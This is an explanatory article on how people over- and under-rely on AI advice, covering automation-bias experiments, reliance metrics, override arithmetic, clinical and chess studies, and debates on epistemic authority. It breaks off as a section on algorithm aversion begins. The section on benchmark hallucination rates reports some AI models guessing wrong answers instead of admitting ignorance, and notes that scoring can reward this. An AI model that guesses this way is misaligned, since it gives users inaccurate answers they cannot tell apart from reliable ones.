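# Human overreliance on AI advice in games and decisions

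## What overreliance on machine advice is and how it is measured

Overreliance on machine advice means following a computer's recommendation when one's own judgement, or a check one could have made, would have led to a better decision. Underreliance means rejecting a recommendation that was better than one's own judgement. Both can occur wherever a program recommends and a person decides, such as when a doctor reads a scan that software has already marked, an official sees a computed risk score beside an application, or a chess player looks up the move a program recommends.

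Reliance is a neutral term, meaning that the advice determines the decision, whether or not the advice is right. It describes behavior, so it differs from trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that taking the advice is the best option available. A questionnaire about trust would not detect this reliance. People can also be reluctant to use a program's advice even when it is good, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

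### Formal and real authority

In all these examples the person has the last word but may not control the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished two kinds of authority in firms and governments: formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board they hardly influence, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions send up.

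Their model shows how the two come apart. A principal hires an agent to look into several projects that all look alike from the outside, at least one of which would be a disaster. By spending effort, the principal learns what every project would yield with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. Otherwise each of them learns nothing. An informed principal picks her own favourite and has no need of the agent. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because the agent's favourite brings her on average a positive fraction α of what her own favourite would bring, while a blind pick might bring the disaster. Her expected payoff is

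$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha\,B - g_P(E)$$

where B is the profit from her favourite project and g_P(E) is what it costs her to inform herself. Suppose E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The principal then settles the matter in 20% of cases and the agent in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8% neither knows anything and no project goes ahead. She could overrule the agent every single time, so her formal authority is complete, but her real authority covers a fifth of the decisions.

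When a machine takes the agent's place, the roles are reversed. The human keeps formal authority, but the machine acquires real authority, in the sense that the person would have carried out whatever it recommended. A chess player who finds a move unaided and then sees the program recommend the same one has kept real authority, even though an onlooker would see the same move from a player who copied it.

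Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and neither is rare in a hospital or a benefits office. Papers on AI add other conditions. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers retain formal sign-off. People who think a system is more competent than they are may also start deferring to it without any rule requiring them to, according to *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025). *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats a human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it.

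In Aghion and Tirole's economic model, the agent has private interests, and α falls as those interests diverge from the principal's. A chess program has no private interests, so the main worry is error. In the model, rubber-stamping is the best available policy for a principal who knows nothing, and the same applies to a person advised by a machine. A role reversal therefore doesn't prove overreliance, which depends on what the person could have found out and how much effort that would have taken.

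### Automation bias in the flight simulator

The experiment that shaped the field made it very easy to check the machine's advice. It grew out of cockpit research in the 1990s, when computers were taking over tasks such as navigation and fault diagnosis. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of computerised aircraft on simulated flights. They used the term automation bias for errors that come from treating automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means relying on the cue instead of looking and thinking.

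Errors from overreliance on machine advice come in two types. A commission error is doing something wrong because the machine recommended it. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alert. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, still uses this distinction.

An omission error is hard to attribute to the machine because people also miss things when they have no aid. To address this, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an aid on the same events, in an experiment published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first study to make that comparison directly. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, set out the full design.

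Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft's symbol passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had only these instruments, while the other half also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that showed when an event occurred and which action to take. Skitka's team told them that the aid was not completely reliable and that the instruments always were. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events in a session. On six it showed nothing although a response was due, and on the other six it displayed a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

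| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | no directives shown |
| Correct responses, of the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row shows omission errors. Students with the aid missed the same events, displayed on the same screen, more than ten times as often as students without it. Only one student in the aided group made no commission errors, and nearly a quarter followed all six false directives.

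Retellings often omit the bottom row. Students who had the aid got five more events right than students who did not. Researchers call this gain over the human alone augmentation. Synergy is the gain over the better of the human and the machine working alone, and here there was almost none. Always following the aid would have produced 88 correct responses, and the students who had it got 88.67. They added almost nothing as a safeguard against the aid's failures, although the unaided group, drawn from the same pool of students, handled nearly all of the twelve events where the aid failed correctly.

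This is overreliance in the strict sense, because the check was available on the same screen and every student in the aided group later recalled that the instruments were accurate. Why they skipped the check is less clear. Their own reports don't suggest that they overrated the aid, since they guessed that it announced about 81% of events and the true figure was 94%. Commission errors were much more closely correlated with agreement that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task (a correlation of 0.66). But the students answered that question after the session, so they may have been describing what they had done as much as explaining it.

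The error does not seem to be limited to students flying for course credit, who have little to lose. Aviation Today also reported on trials in which pilots received a false engine-fire message during a simulated flight. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

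### The judge–advisor set-up and the weight of advice

Comparing groups can show that an aid changes behaviour, but not what a particular student would have done on a particular event without the prompt, so it cannot establish who held real authority over that decision. To study individual decisions, researchers borrowed the judge–advisor system from the psychology of advice between people. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley with introducing it. The "judge" answers a question alone, receives advice, and then gives a final answer, on which the advisor has no vote. Any difference between the first and final answers shows the effect of the advice.

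Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice has become nearly standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this method. It makes people form their own view first, which someone asking a chatbot a question doesn't have to do, so the results may understate how much people overrely on AI outside the laboratory.

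When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, a program advises 140, and the person's final estimate is 130. The estimate moved by 30 out of a possible 40, so the weight given to the advice is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it fully. If the advice matches the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the case is excluded.

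*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* puts the typical mean weight on advice in judge–advisor studies at 0.3, which suggests that people favour their own judgement. It also repeats a warning from the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick against reading such a mean too literally. The mean is 0.3 if ten people each move three tenths of the way towards the advice, and also if three adopt it entirely and seven ignore it, but only in the second group has anyone handed the decision over.

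The weight of advice also doesn't account for whether the advice was good. If the jar holds 140 sweets, a weight of 0.75 was too low, and if it holds 100, any weight above zero made the estimate worse. The measure records only how far people move toward the advice, so judging whether they moved too far requires the true answer.

### Counting errors when answers are right or wrong

Many decisions have only two possible answers, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, or whether a tumour is present. In these cases, counting how often people end up agreeing with wrong advice combines those who abandoned a correct answer after seeing the advice with those who had already made the same mistake on their own. Schemmer and colleagues therefore keep only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, and sort them by which was right.

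| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |

Two ratios measure how well a person judges AI advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those in which the person began right and the AI was wrong. If that happens in 4 of 10 such cases, relative self-reliance is 0.4 and overreliance is 0.6. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those in which the person began wrong and the AI was right. If someone switches in 14 of 20 such cases, relative AI reliance is 0.7 and underreliance is 0.3. A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both ratios. Someone who always follows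 the advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

The choice of denominator can change the result substantially. If the first example included ten more cases in which the person and the AI began with the same wrong answer and the person stuck to it, the person would agree with wrong advice in 16 of 20 cases. The crude measure would then give 80% overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' ratio would give 60%. Raees and Papangelis found both ways of counting in current use, in about ten studies each, with no agreement on which to prefer, so rates of "overreliance" reported in two papers may measure different things.

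Measuring the two sides separately also matters because a single combined score can hide whether people got better at catching the AI's mistakes. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

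### Why following wrong advice can be sound judgement

All these counts are based on how a decision turned out. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it punishes people for bad luck. For example, a program might predict repayment for two identical loan applications, and a bank officer might follow its advice both times. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the outcome-graded standard counts the officer as right to follow the program in the first case and wrong in the second, though the officer had no way to tell the two apart.

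Fok's alternative, strategy-graded reliance, is based on which party a person should have expected to be right, given what was known at the time. If the person is right 60% of the time on a task and a program is right 99.999% of the time, the person should go with the program when unsure, even on the rare occasion when the program turns out to be wrong.

Not every accepted error is excusable. Schemmer and colleagues separate an adviser's random errors, which have no detectable pattern, from systematic ones, which a person may learn to recognise. In Fok's example, photographers know that automatic exposure goes wrong on snow, so they override it there. The students in the flight simulator were in an even better position, because they could read the gauge and did not need to estimate anybody's reliability.

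In laboratory studies, experimenters often supply more wrong advice than the program would normally produce, so that there are enough errors to study. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews with the help of a program that was 86% accurate. They chose the 16 reviews so that the program was wrong on eight of them, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. This design measures how well people can tell good advice from bad, but not how often they would go wrong in ordinary use, where such a program errs about one time in seven.

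Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found a contradiction in the conventional scoring. Teams of people and programs often do better than the people alone but worse than the program alone, which suggests the people should have followed the program more. Yet most of the same teams' errors are cases where people accepted wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less.

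Guo and colleagues address this by splitting the loss into reliance loss and discrimination loss. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the program's answer when the two disagree, and compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose they disagree 100 times, with the program right 70 times and the person 30 times, and a careful look at each case would reveal which is right. The ideal decision-maker follows the program 70 times and gets all 100 right. Someone who also follows it 70 times, but picks those cases at random, gets 58 right on average (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). The 42 lost cases are discrimination loss, because this person relies on the program as often as the ideal decision-maker but fails to tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows the program every time gets 70 right. By this definition that person over-relies,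 and the 30 lost cases are reliance loss, but the result is still better than picking at random. Advice to "rely less" would help either person only if it came with some way to tell the cases apart.

### Chess engines, Elo ratings and evaluations

Grading strategies in this way requires knowing how good the person and the machine each are. For most work nobody knows this precisely, but in chess it is on record. A chess engine is a program that recommends moves by searching through possible continuations, scoring the positions they lead to, and working back to the most promising move. The score, called an evaluation, is traditionally measured in pawns, so +1.00 means that White has an advantage worth roughly one extra pawn, and −1.00 means that Black does. (Stockfish, a leading free engine, now scales its numbers so that +1.00 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning in games between engines.)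 Evaluations can be used to measure how bad each mistake is. If White's best move keeps an evaluation of +0.50 and the move played leads to −0.30, the mistake loses 0.80.

Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo, measure a player's strength from past results. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect an average score per game of

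$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

with a draw counting as half a point. That comes to 0.76 for a lead of 200 points and 0.91 for a lead of 400. The best human players have ratings a little above 2800, and lists that rank engines put the strongest above 3500. Engines mostly play each other, so the two scales do not line up exactly, but a gap of 700 points would leave the human with fewer than two points from a hundred games.

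Chess therefore suits this research unusually well. Researchers can use a player's rating and the engine's evaluations to measure how strong each party is, how good a given piece of advice was, and how much the player lost or gained by following or rejecting it. They can also compare the human alone, the engine alone and the two together on the same positions. But chess differs from most workplaces in that the rules are fixed, nothing on the board is hidden, and the player and the engine share the goal of winning. An engine also usually judges the quality of the moves, so if a player overrides the adviser with a better move, it will be scored as a mistake unless the scoring uses a stronger engine or a longer search.

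## When following the machine is the better choice

A person who makes the final decision can improve on a machine that is usually right only by telling its mistakes from its correct answers. Simple arithmetic shows how well the person must do this, which gives a standard for judging the experiments on advice.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The person is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%. Their errors are independent, meaning the AI is no more likely to fail on the questions the person gets wrong than on any others. Both are right on 595 questions and both are wrong on 45. They disagree on the remaining 360, where the AI is right 255 times and the person 105 times.

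Someone who always follows the AI gets 850 right. Suppose someone else overrides it selectively. In the 105 cases where the AI is wrong and they are right, they override it 40% of the time and gain 42 correct answers. In the 255 cases where the AI is right and they disagree, they override it 20% of the time and lose 51. They end up with 841, which is worse than never overriding. They are twice as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, but right advice is so much more common that the losses outweigh the gains. If they rejected right advice only 10% of the time, they would get about 866.

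The general condition follows from comparing gains with losses. Let h be the person's accuracy and a the AI's. Let c be the share of AI errors the person catches and r the share of correct advice the person rejects, both counted over the disagreements. Overriding gains c·h(1−a) and loses r·a(1−h), so it pays only if

$$\frac{c}{r} > \frac{a(1-h)}{h(1-a)}$$

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. In the example it is 2.4, and the person who got 841 had a ratio of only 2. The threshold rises steeply as the AI improves, even though the person has become no worse:

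| AI accuracy (person: 70%) | Disagreements per 1,000 | AI right | Person right | Threshold for c/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 420 | 210 | 210 | 1 |
| 85% | 360 | 255 | 105 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 320 | 285 | 35 | 8.1 |
| 98% | 308 | 294 | 14 | 21 |
| 99% | 304 | 297 | 7 | 42 |

When an AI is right 98% of the time, a person who always knew when to reject its advice would get only 14 more answers right per thousand than someone who always followed it. A person who made those 14 corrections but also rejected one in 21 of the AI's correct answers would lose the whole gain.

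For a person and an AI together to beat the AI alone, more than half of the person's overrides must be right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this condition Human Correction in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They prove that it is necessary and sufficient if the AI is more accurate than the person and the pair always keeps an answer on which both agree.

Counting answers this way treats all errors as equally bad, but they often are not. If missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a doctor's overrides of an AI's all-clear prevent as much harm as they cause even when only one in eleven is right.

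### Correlated errors and private information

People and machines often fail on the same questions, for instance because the scan they both read is blurred, so the person can correct fewer of the machine's errors. Suppose the accuracies stay at 70% and 85%, but both are wrong on 105 questions instead of 45. They then disagree on 240, where the AI is right 195 times and the person 45 times, and the threshold rises from 2.4 to 4.3. If the person fails on every question the AI gets wrong, they can't correct any of its errors. If the two never failed on the same question, the threshold would still be 2.

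Low correlation only creates opportunities, which the person still has to recognise. Campagner and colleagues build on a theorem by Peng and colleagues that a rule using only the two parties' overall accuracies generally cannot do better than both of them. To do better than both, the person needs information about the individual case that shows which one to believe.

People can most clearly improve on a machine's advice when they have information that the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this evening, as he does almost every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, however good its record.

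Suppose that in 50 further decisions the person knows a fact of this kind, and so is right 95% of the time, while the AI is right only 40% of the time. Overriding the AI every time gives 47 or 48 correct answers instead of 20. The person doesn't need to work out which of the AI's answers are wrong, because they are the better judge in these cases. The formula should therefore use the accuracies for the kind of case at hand, not the overall averages.

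The risk is that people mistake ordinary cases for broken-leg exceptions. Following the person's judgement instead of the AI's in an ordinary case reduces the number of correct answers by 0.15 on average, so treating about 180 ordinary cases as exceptions would cancel the gain from the 50 real ones.

### Augmentation and synergy

If t is the accuracy of the final decisions, augmentation and synergy can be written as

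$$\text{augmentation} = t - h \qquad\qquad \text{synergy} = t - \max(h, a)$$

The person who got 841 right had augmentation of 14.1 percentage points and synergy of −0.9. Someone who copied every AI answer would have had augmentation of 15 points and synergy of zero. Augmentation alone therefore can't show that the person contributed anything.

Experiments often measure augmentation but not synergy. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of related chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that evaluated synergy. They warn that an improvement in human play does not establish synergy. The hardest test is correspondence chess, where players may consult engines far stronger than they are.

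*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the first large synthesis, collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. To pool accuracy, error and quality scores, it expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the human or the AI performed better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). On average, leaving the task to the stronger of the two would have given better results on the measures the experimenters chose.

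Generative AI has not reversed this. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35, though only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone. Without outlying experiments, synergy was still negative, at −0.20. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably tested weaker models than those now in use. Better models would give better advice, but they would also make synergy harder to achieve, because a person and an AI together would have to outperform a stronger AI.

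These averages combine tasks with very different results. In the 2024 data, synergy was negative for decisions between fixed options (−0.27) and positive for creative tasks such as writing (0.19), though the creative estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more than the type of task. The combination beat both when people were better (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

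Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. The bird result fits this well. If the errors were independent, even a perfect judge of the advice would have reached only about 95%.

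A simpler explanation, which may work alongside theirs, is that people tend to stay close to their own first answer, as the typical weight of advice of 0.3 suggests. This habit keeps them near the better answer when they are stronger than the AI, but it makes them reject good advice when the AI is stronger.

### What clinicians did with right and wrong advice

Data from Campagner and colleagues help distinguish between the two explanations. They re-examined seven clinical datasets in which medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The advice came from real AI tools in the X-ray and colorectal studies and from simulated ones in the other five. The published counts can be used to calculate each group's ratio of errors caught to correct advice rejected and compare it with the threshold for beating the AI.

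| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Ratio achieved | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat patterns in ECGs | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.45 | 2.08 |
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 1.34 | 2.11 |
| Inflammatory lesions of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 4.70 | 0.94 |
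| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 2.74 | 0.72 |

The combination achieved synergy in the last three datasets, the only ones where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. Improving on their own accuracy was therefore harder than beating the AI's. The clinicians improved on it because most of their switches to the AI's answer were right.

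In the four failures, Campagner and colleagues' counts show that the clinicians relied too little on the AI. The clinicians kept their own answer in 85% to 91% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in 59% to 84% of those where the AI was right. In the ECG study, they rejected 102 correct AI answers while catching 71 wrong ones. This supports the simpler explanation over the "dominance trap" the researchers propose, in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. The judge–advisor set-up may have strengthened the clinicians' habit of keeping their own answers, since they had already committed to a diagnosis.

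The colitis specialists show that telling good advice from bad matters too. They also rejected about two thirds of the correct advice they disagreed with, yet they came out slightly ahead because sticking with their own answers was the better default. The orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays were both accurate and selective. They rejected only 19% of the correct advice they disagreed with, and they gained the most, though the size of that gain is uncertain because only seven of them took part, reading 12 images.

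If the problem is telling good advice from bad, teaching people where the AI goes wrong should help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 370 results from the 2024 synthesis and found more synergy in experiments that told people whether their decisions had been right and that explained the AI's answers. The original analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Both analyses compare experiments that differ in many other ways, so neither establishes causation. In the 2026 data, synergy was greater when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, which removes many of the occasions for overriding the AI.

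An AI's stated confidence can also help people decide when to follow it, so two equally accurate advisers can differ in usefulness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence tracked their correctness. It measured this as the probability that an adviser was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness. For each 0.1 increase in this measure, final decisions gained about two percentage points relative to the better of person and AI.

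### Advisers that guess

An AI gives the clearest signal of when not to rely on it by declining to answer when it would only be guessing. Suppose the AI in the opening example answers 700 of the 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on the other 300, getting half of them right. Its total is 850, as before. If it instead declined to answer those 300, and the person answered them with the usual 70% accuracy, the total would be 910. The person would gain 60 correct answers without having to spot any of the AI's errors, because the AI would have marked the doubtful questions.

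Current models differ greatly in this habit. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it consists of 3,000 open-answer questions that models must answer without tools such as web search. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know.

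In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra.

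GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. Its accuracy was second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. How far a user can trust an answer depends on both accuracy and guessing rate. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and about 2% wrongly (4% of the remaining 52%), so about 96% of the answers it gave were right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly but also guessed more often, so about 93% of its answers were right. A model with Carbon's accuracy and a guessing rate of 59% would answer about a quarter of the questions wrongly, and only 70% of its answers would be right.

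The last model would be by far the worst adviser of the three for someone who tends to accept what a chatbot tells them, although it knows more than Argon. Test scores can still favour it. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test that rewards correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourages developers to have their models attempt every question. The rates come from difficult questions answered from memory, so they describe a tendency to guess and do not predict how often a model with web search will be wrong in everyday use.

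### Should a better judge's verdict replace one's own reasons?

Someone who has no such signal, and whose adviser has the better record, seems to have no good reason to override the adviser. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed this idea into a theory of authority for rules and commands in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended it to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Both defend pre-emption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons instead of being weighed with them. Raz compares it to arbitration. Two people in a dispute agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling, which is supposed to rest on the arguments they presented. If they then weigh the ruling against those arguments, they count the arguments twice and lose the benefit of having an arbitrator.

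The argument from the adviser's record runs as follows:

1. On some range of questions, the adviser is right more often than the person, and the person has good grounds for believing this.
2. On these questions, the person wants to be right.
3. A person who weighs the adviser's verdict against their own reasons will sometimes decide against the verdict.
4. On those occasions, the person will be wrong more often than the adviser.
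5. Weighing therefore leads to more errors than adopting every verdict.
6. So the verdict should replace the person's own reasons.

In the opening example, someone who overrides the AI in a random fifth of the disagreements loses 51 correct answers and gains 21, ending with 820 correct instead of 850.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which amounts to the claim that the person can't clear the override threshold. Raz restricts this premise to people who have no other relevant information, and it holds for them. It fails for the person who got 866 right and for the observer who knows about the broken leg. Neither case refutes Raz, because he allows that authority can be limited to the questions on which the adviser does better. But both cases show that a good overall record can't settle how far the adviser's authority extends.

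The conclusion also may not follow, because a person can act on every verdict and still learn something from their own reasons. In the example, the AI is right in 93% of the cases where the person agrees with it (595 of 640) but only 71% of those where they disagree (255 of 360). Someone who ignored their own view would be 85% confident in both. They would choose the same answers as someone who considered it, but they would not know which ones deserve a second opinion. Critics of pre-emption therefore hold that people should consider all their evidence, including the verdict and their own reasons. This works only if people combine the two correctly, and radiologists, for example, make systematic errors when they combine an AI's finding with their own reading.

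Jennifer Lackey raised a different objection in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). If the verdict replaces a person's own reasons, the person has no reasons left to reject an absurd or monstrous one. Suppose a follower has good grounds to trust a religious leader, and the leader declares that some obvious cruelty is permissible. The follower's conviction that it is wrong is one of the reasons the verdict has replaced. Lackey concludes that people should treat experts as advisers, weighing their testimony as evidence, and not as authorities in this sense.

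One reply draws on Raz's distinction between great mistakes and clear ones. The total of a long column of figures may be wrong by thousands, and nobody will notice without adding it up again. But if exactly one of the figures has a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, however small the error. A person can reject a clear mistake without redoing the authority's work, so an exception for such mistakes would keep most of the benefit of deferring. Raz took no position on whether authority has this limit.

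Another reply starts from Zagzebski's view that authority rests on the follower judging conscientiously that the source deserves trust. A monstrous verdict can destroy that trust and so end the authority. But the follower loses trust because the verdict seems monstrous, which relies on the conviction that was supposed to be set aside. Thomas Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority* (2021), accepts the consequence that Lackey finds intolerable. He argues that laypeople should not reject an expert's judgement merely because it seems outrageous to them, since their sense of what is outrageous is unreliable in a field they do not understand.

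A person's sense that advice is absurd is more reliable in some fields than in others, and the override threshold can help them decide when to act on it. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time and the threshold is 21. If its advice seems absurd to a person in 40% of the cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right, but in only 1% of the cases where the AI is right and the person is wrong, the ratio is 40. That is above the threshold, so the person should reject advice that seems absurd. If the 1% were 5%, the ratio would be 8, and the person should follow the advice anyway. A club player should probably follow an engine's moves even when they seem absurd, because strong engine moves often look pointless to weaker players. Someone who asks a chatbot to add up a bill and gets a total lower than one of the items should reject the answer.

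Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI can be an authority. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that high predictive accuracy isn't enough, because expertise in their sense requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They do think a person who has properly mastered such a system can form a hybrid with it that qualifies. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that an AI can be an authority even if it has no beliefs or intentions. He says the usual model, an expert who intends to pass on beliefs to laypeople, describes only one of several kinds of epistemic authority.

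People can decide whether to follow or override the machine without settling much of this dispute. The argument from the record relies only on the adviser's accuracy, and would apply equally to a thermometer. The important premise is the first, that the person has good reason to think the adviser is better on the questions at hand. A chess engine satisfies it as well as any human expert could, because its rating comes from the same task it gives advice on. A chatbot may answer questions about medicine, tax law and local history, and its record on one subject is weak evidence about the others. A human specialist would often say when a question is outside their competence, but a model may guess instead, and the user then has to discover its limits.

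## How people weigh machine advice against a view they already hold

Most of the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' datasets kept their own diagnosis more often than they should have when an AI disagreed with them. Psychologists had already found this habit in people advised by other people. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger named it egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). It means that people who already have an answer move towards the advice, but less than its quality warrants.

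### What egocentric discounting costs

For numerical estimates, a short calculation shows when the habit matters. Suppose the errors of the person and the machine are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let σ_p be the person's typical error (the square root of the average squared error), σ_m the machine's, and w the weight of advice. The average squared error of the final estimate is then

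$$(1-w)^2\sigma_p^2 + w^2\sigma_m^2$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_m^2}$$

The table compares this best weight with the typical weight of 0.3 and with copying the machine. The person's own typical error is set at 1.

| Machine's typical error | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at weight 0.3 | Error when copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as the person) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
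| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

When a person and their adviser are equally accurate, discounting the advice does little harm, and giving it a weight of 0.3 is much better than copying it. But someone who keeps to 0.3 gains almost nothing as the adviser improves, because 70% of their own error stays in the final estimate. With a machine four times as precise as they are, their error is nearly three times what it would be with the best weight.

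Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people favor their own opinion over advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Other psychologists have proposed that people think they are better than average, or that they anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little.

In *Vigilant Conservatism in Evaluating Communicated Information* (2018), Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested the first explanation, that people stick to an answer because they have good reasons for it. On some questions, they secretly presented a participant's own answer as someone else's advice and a different answer as the participant's own. If the explanation were right, participants should have been drawn to their original answer even when it was labelled as advice, but they favoured whichever answer they believed was theirs. The researchers suggested that people are wary of advice in general because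 advisers' interests may differ from their own. There is less reason to be wary of a chess engine in this way, though it may be reasonable to be wary of a chatbot whose maker has something to sell.

Discounting doesn't protect people from bad advice either. In *Better Decisions with Good Advice from Humans or Algorithms?*, Al Hussari, Brück and colleagues varied both the adviser and the quality of the advice in a laboratory experiment on business decisions. Compared with no advice, good advice improved decisions and poor advice made them worse. People who move part of the way towards all advice will still follow bad advice too far, while not moving far enough to benefit fully from good advice.

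### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two seemingly contradictory papers from before chatbots became widespread shaped the debate over whether people discount advice from machines more heavily than advice from others.

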